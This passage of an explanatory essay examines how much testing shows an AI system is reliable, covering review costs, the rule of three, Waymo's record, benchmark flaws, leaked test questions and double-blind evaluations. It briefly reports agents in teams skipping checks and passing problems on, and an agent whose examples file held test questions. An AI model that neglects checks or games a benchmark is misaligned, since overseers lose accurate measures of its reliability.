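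Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, and warned that other fields may not have seen the same acceleration. Models may therefore also improve most slowly in the domains with the fewest ways to catch an error.

### Human reviewers

When software can't check an agent's work, people have to, and the agent's value then depends on how long checking takes. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a job that takes a person 27 hours, and a reviewer needs two hours to tell whether it succeeded and redoes the job from scratch if it didn't. The job then takes an average of 15.5 hours of human time, which saves 11.5 hours even though the agent fails half the time. But if the review takes more than 13.5 hours, doing the job without the agent would be quicker.

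People are also poor at watching for rare faults. In experiments Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a clock-like dial for occasional double jumps of its pointer, and they missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. Rarity matters as well as tiredness. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

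If claims reviewers behaved in the same way, cutting a system's error rate from 50% to 1% would reduce its errors to a fiftieth, but the errors left after review would fall only to about a twelfth, from 3.5% of claims to 0.3%. Better models would still leave fewer errors, but reviewers would remove fewer errors at the same cost per claim. METR also writes in its January note that halving the number of times an agent needs help may not halve the work, because the remaining failures are likely to be more complicated.

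### Teams of agents

Companies may hope to replace some of these reviewers with teams of agents that check one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) investigated why such teams can act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, which is also common in groups of people. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on.

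Letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticise one another's work did not reliably help. Naming one agent as the safety lead did make teams safer, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. The copies in the Towers of Hanoi experiment avoided the problem because each answered the same question separately, with no information about the others. An insurer might instead give each agent a different task, with one reading the claim, another calculating the payment and a third writing the letter. Unless the insurer makes one of them responsible for checking the decision, each may leave the check to the others.

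## How much testing would show that a system is reliable enough?

An insurer needs to know how often a system gets claims wrong before letting it decide them without review. Even a model that needs no training on claims has to pass a test on them, and the same is true in every other field. The size of each test depends mainly on how rare the errors have to be.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a share p of claims, and the insurer tests it on n claims drawn at random from those it will handle. If the failures are unrelated, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. By convention, the insurer can rule out any failure rate that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate it can't rule out is the one for which:

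(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were then claiming no deaths or even no complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without complications can rule out only complication rates above about 3%.

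To show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 claims, the insurer therefore needs to run about 3,000 test cases without a failure. Testing fifty domains would take 150,000 cases. At the $50 per case assumed earlier, the 3,000 test cases for one domain would cost $150,000, more than the $100,000 for the training cases.

Running fifty tests also makes it more likely that some system will pass by luck. If every system failed exactly once in 1,000 claims, two or three of the fifty would probably still pass. To keep the chance of wrongly passing any of them to at most 5%, a company needs about 6,900 trials without a failure in each domain, or 345,000 altogether.

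Good systems can fail the test too. One that errs on average once in 3,000 claims has only a 37% chance of getting through 3,000 without an error. The insurer could instead test 10,500 claims and allow up to five errors, which gives the same protection against a bad system and raises the good system's chance of passing to 86%. The insurer has to fix both numbers in advance, because the 95% confidence no longer holds if it keeps extending the test until the result looks acceptable.

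### The same sum for self-driving cars

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to cars. In the United States, 1.09 people died in 2013 for every 100 million miles driven. Showing that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. They concluded that test-driving alone could not show that driverless cars are safe before their release, and that the task gets harder as the cars get better, because failures become rarer.

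Ten years later, the robotaxi company Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost the 275 million in the calculation. It covered them largely by carrying passengers. But 275 million miles would be enough only if there were no deaths, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million.

The evidence on more common accidents is much stronger. Waymo says its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 crashes instead of 1,026, and 185 is enough to estimate the rate to within about 15%. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), an independent study covering roughly 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

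Language models can complete trials much faster than cars can. An insurer can run thousands of old claims through a model in an afternoon, but establishing the right answers takes longer.

### When a clean result means less than it seems

A test covers only the kind of work it samples. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped beforehand, so their record can't be applied to country lanes. An insurer's test could mislead in the same way if it included too few complicated claims. Suppose a system gets 0.1% of simple claims and 3% of complicated ones wrong. If a tenth of the test claims are complicated, its error rate in the test will be about 0.39%. But if three-tenths of customers' claims are complicated, its real error rate will be 0.97%.

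Repeating cases doesn't help much either. Running 300 claims ten times each produces 3,000 trials, but if the system always fails on the same claims, those trials are only as informative as 300. Testing also gives less assurance about small groups of customers. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule of three applies to subgroups as well. If only 60 of the insurer's 3,000 clean trials concern floods, the failure rate on flood claims could still be as high as 5%.

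The trials should also cover the whole application, including its search software and instructions. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues) describes a pilot in which NIST, the American standards agency, did this. Five organisations submitted seven applications, which NIST tested at three levels, including red teaming, where people deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

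Errors in the answer key matter more as systems improve. If 1% of the insurer's reference answers are wrong, a flawless system will appear to fail about 30 of 3,000 claims. Published benchmarks can be much worse. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer service test described earlier, reports that 24 of the 50 have known faults in their grading or instructions. The page for the other 26 gives examples, such as wrong passenger details, dates that have already passed, and answer keys that require an agent to cancel a flight against the airline's policy.

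The highest accuracy on these pages is 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the 26 sound ones. An agent with both scores would have passed only about a third of the faulty tasks, so a buyer who saw only the lower score would badly underestimate the agent. The benchmark's maintainers released a successor with corrected tasks in March 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*.

Checking every apparent failure by hand finds many errors in the answer key, but it misses those where the system's answer matches the key's wrong answer. This risk is greater if a language model drafted the key.

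Graders can miss failures as well. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harms before trusting their report that they found none. If an automatic grader misses 30% of the insurer's failures, 3,000 trials with no detected failures show only that the failure rate is below about one in 700. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 would take about 4,300 such trials.

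Even a perfect test result applies only to the model version tested. Google set October 16, 2026 as the retirement date for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and *Benchmark*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes one team's search for a replacement. The team ran its 12 prompts once on each of three models and read all the outputs. Even 12 perfect answers would leave a failure rate of up to 22% possible, though this may be a sensible way to choose between models.

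An insurer can rerun its 3,000 test claims on a new model with little work if each has a fixed answer, such as an amount to pay. If the system writes letters, somebody has to grade 3,000 new letters. The claims also change over time. A test set collected in summer contains no claims for frozen pipes, and if customers learn that the system rarely questions claims under $500, they may submit many more claims just below that amount.

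### Who should write the tests?

Norman, Rivera and Hughes want every domain to have its own hallucination tests that developers can repeat, outsiders can inspect and experts help write from the start. Their experiment in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* shows why the experts matter. A political consultant, a physician and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 64 questions about voting procedures and medical diagnoses, and an automatic grader scored all the answers.

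The grader gave the physician a considerably worse hallucination score than GPT-3.5 Turbo. It detected about three times the density of factual claims in his answers, and he cited no sources because doctors don't normally cite them to patients. When the researchers asked what he would cite if he had to, he said "med school." GPT-3.5 Turbo is long out of date, but the fault was in the grading and could benefit a newer model just as easily. The researchers wrote the medical questions without the physician.

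The obvious objection is cost. Norman and colleagues concede that experts are expensive and that questions written for one domain are unlikely to be useful even in a closely related one. This supports premise 3, at least for test data. They reply that the cost is tiny compared with the cost of training a model, and that many teams can share a good set of questions until the science or the law changes. They doubt that the market will provide enough of these sets, because a company that pays for a public test also helps its competitors.

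The reply is persuasive for medicine or tax law, where thousands of organisations need the same answers. It is weaker for one insurer's way of handling dripping pipes, because nobody else has a reason to pay for a test of it. Another serious practical problem with open tests is that published questions can end up in the next model's training data.

### Leaked questions and double-blind tests

Test questions often leak. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites *Benchmarking benchmark leakage in large language models* (2024), which found strong evidence of leaked questions in about half of the 31 models it examined. Another study it cites found that leaks inflate scores more in larger models. Agents can also get the answers from the software around the model. Princeton removed one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard in December 2025 because the agent's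 file of worked examples included questions from the test.

A developer can gain an unfair advantage by entering a leaderboard many times, even without seeing any questions in advance. Trask and colleagues cite a laboratory that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best result. If all 27 were equally good and chance typically moved each score by a point, the best score would be about two points too high.

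Keeping test questions secret is difficult when the model is secret too. An evaluator who sends questions through a company's API reveals them to the company, and few companies will hand over their model's weights. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial of double-blind evaluation, which is meant to avoid this problem. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the trial as the first for a proprietary model of this class.

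The trial used a secure enclave, a computing environment whose chips encrypt its memory so that the computer's owner can't read it. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Both sides check the fingerprint, approve the code and send it their material over encrypted connections. The enclave then runs the questions through the model, sends the results to the evaluator and shuts down.

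AVERI, an independent institute that evaluates AI, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in this way with safety prompts that no model had processed before. The prompts came from MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate set about harmful content in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that Anthropic and Britain's institute had tried the same software in 2024, but only with a public model and public data.

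The evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent, because the enclave ran in Google's cloud, Google's services signed and verified the fingerprint, and some of Google's code remained closed to inspection. AVERI knew about the closed code and accepted the arrangement. Trask and colleagues report that the method added less than 5% to the computing, and say the main burden is now legal agreements and code review. They don't give the model's scores, so the trial is evidence about the method and not about Gemini.

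An insurer could use the same method to test a supplier's model on real claims without showing customers' files to the supplier. The insurer would still need a representative sample of claims and the correct answer for each.

### Getting by with fewer trials

An insurer can greatly reduce the number of claims it has to test by concentrating on those where mistakes are expensive. Suppose 5% of its claims are for more than $50,000, and it wants a failure rate below one in 1,000 on those but would accept one in 100 on the rest. A random sample would have to contain 60,000 claims to include 3,000 large ones. If the insurer samples the two groups separately, it needs 3,000 large claims and 300 small ones. This works only if it can tell in advance which claims are risky, and sorting by size would miss the risk in a small claim that ends in court.

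An assessment of reliability can also count evidence other than test results. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, a reliability researcher objects that Kalra and Paddock's calculation ignores everything about a car except its miles. The researcher argues that nobody would build an autonomous car without many precautions, and that test miles add to the confidence those precautions give. The researcher still finds the calculation useful for exposing extravagant claims, since it shows how little the miles prove even if nothing changes. Waymo likewise uses its road record as confirmation after the fact and judges readiness by a safety case, a structured argument that draws on many kinds of evidence.

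Suppose a system has passed 3,000 clean trials at one insurer, and a second insurer with similar policies counts each as a third of a trial of its own. The second insurer then needs 2,000 new trials instead of 3,000. If the same held for each of the other 49 domains, the total for all fifty would fall from 150,000 trials to 101,000. But the weight of a third is a judgement and could easily be too high. Even within the Japanese bar exam, models were far less reliable on precedents than on statutes.

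*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using such background knowledge openly, because it is "better to be candid than conservative." Too much caution can lead to bad decisions. After 3,000 clean trials, the upper limit allows 100 wrong decisions in 100,000 claims. If the insurer had considered every failure rate equally likely beforehand, it should expect about 33. If it budgets for 100, it might turn down a system that would save it money.

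According to GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, Kalra and Paddock's report lists other substitutes, including simulators, tests of chosen scenarios and pilot studies. A language model could write thousands of invented claims for the insurer, but they would reveal only problems that someone had thought to include or that the model had generated.

A trial run alongside staff is probably the best option for a business that already does the work by hand. The system and the staff both decide each claim, the insurer acts only on the staff's decision, and experts review the disagreements. At 100,000 claims a year, the insurer would collect 3,000 cases in 11 days. These would reflect the current mix of claims, but such a short trial could miss seasonal ones, and reviewing only disagreements would miss any mistake that the staff and the system both made.

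Monitoring has to continue after release. If the insurer audits a random 1% of claims and the error rate jumps to one in 100, the audit will take about five weeks on average to find the first error. By then the system will have made about 100 errors. Waiting for complaints would be worse, because many customers never challenge a wrong decision. Drug regulators have a similar problem with voluntary reports of side effects from doctors and patients, and they advise against using those reports to calculate how common a side effect is.

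### What standard should a system meet?

The number of trials varies enormously with the standard. The table uses the thresholds from earlier examples and assumes a test without failures.

| Required failure rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| Support desk where an error costs as much as a correct answer saves: below 50% | 5 |
| Insurer where an error costs 49 times as much: below 2% | About 150 |
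| Below one in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| Harmful replies, below one in a million | About 3 million |
| Catastrophic aviation errors, below one in a billion flight hours | About 3 billion hours |

For the insurer's break-even point of 2%, testing 150 cases would cost $7,500 per domain, or $375,000 for fifty domains, which is hardly a barrier to wide deployment. A more lenient test of 850 claims, with up to ten errors allowed, would cost $42,500 per domain, and a system with a true error rate of 1% would pass it about three times in four. By contrast, one aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years to show that it is reliable enough, so aviation has to use engineering analysis as well as test flights. The critics' argument is therefore much stronger for rare, severe harms than for ordinary office mistakes.

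The number of trials needed also depends on the level of confidence chosen. Kalra and Paddock note that car makers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components. Accepting 50% here would cut the 3,000 trials to about 700, while requiring 99% would raise them to 4,600.

Many people would accept a system that makes fewer mistakes than the staff it replaces. But an insurer, for example, may not know how often its staff are wrong until a second group of experts has reviewed a sample of their decisions. If staff get 3% of claims wrong and the system gets 2% wrong, the insurer would also need a separate sample of about 3,800 claims for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even with the same error rate as staff, the system might be less acceptable, because it can repeat the same mistake on every similar claim, whereas different employees tend to make different mistakes.

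Articles 9 and 15 of the European Union's AI Act set no minimum score for high-risk systems. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires them to test against thresholds that they set beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. A provider could meet the duty to report accuracy with an average that hides poor results on flood claims.

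The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance, but does not mention insurance claims in general. These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.
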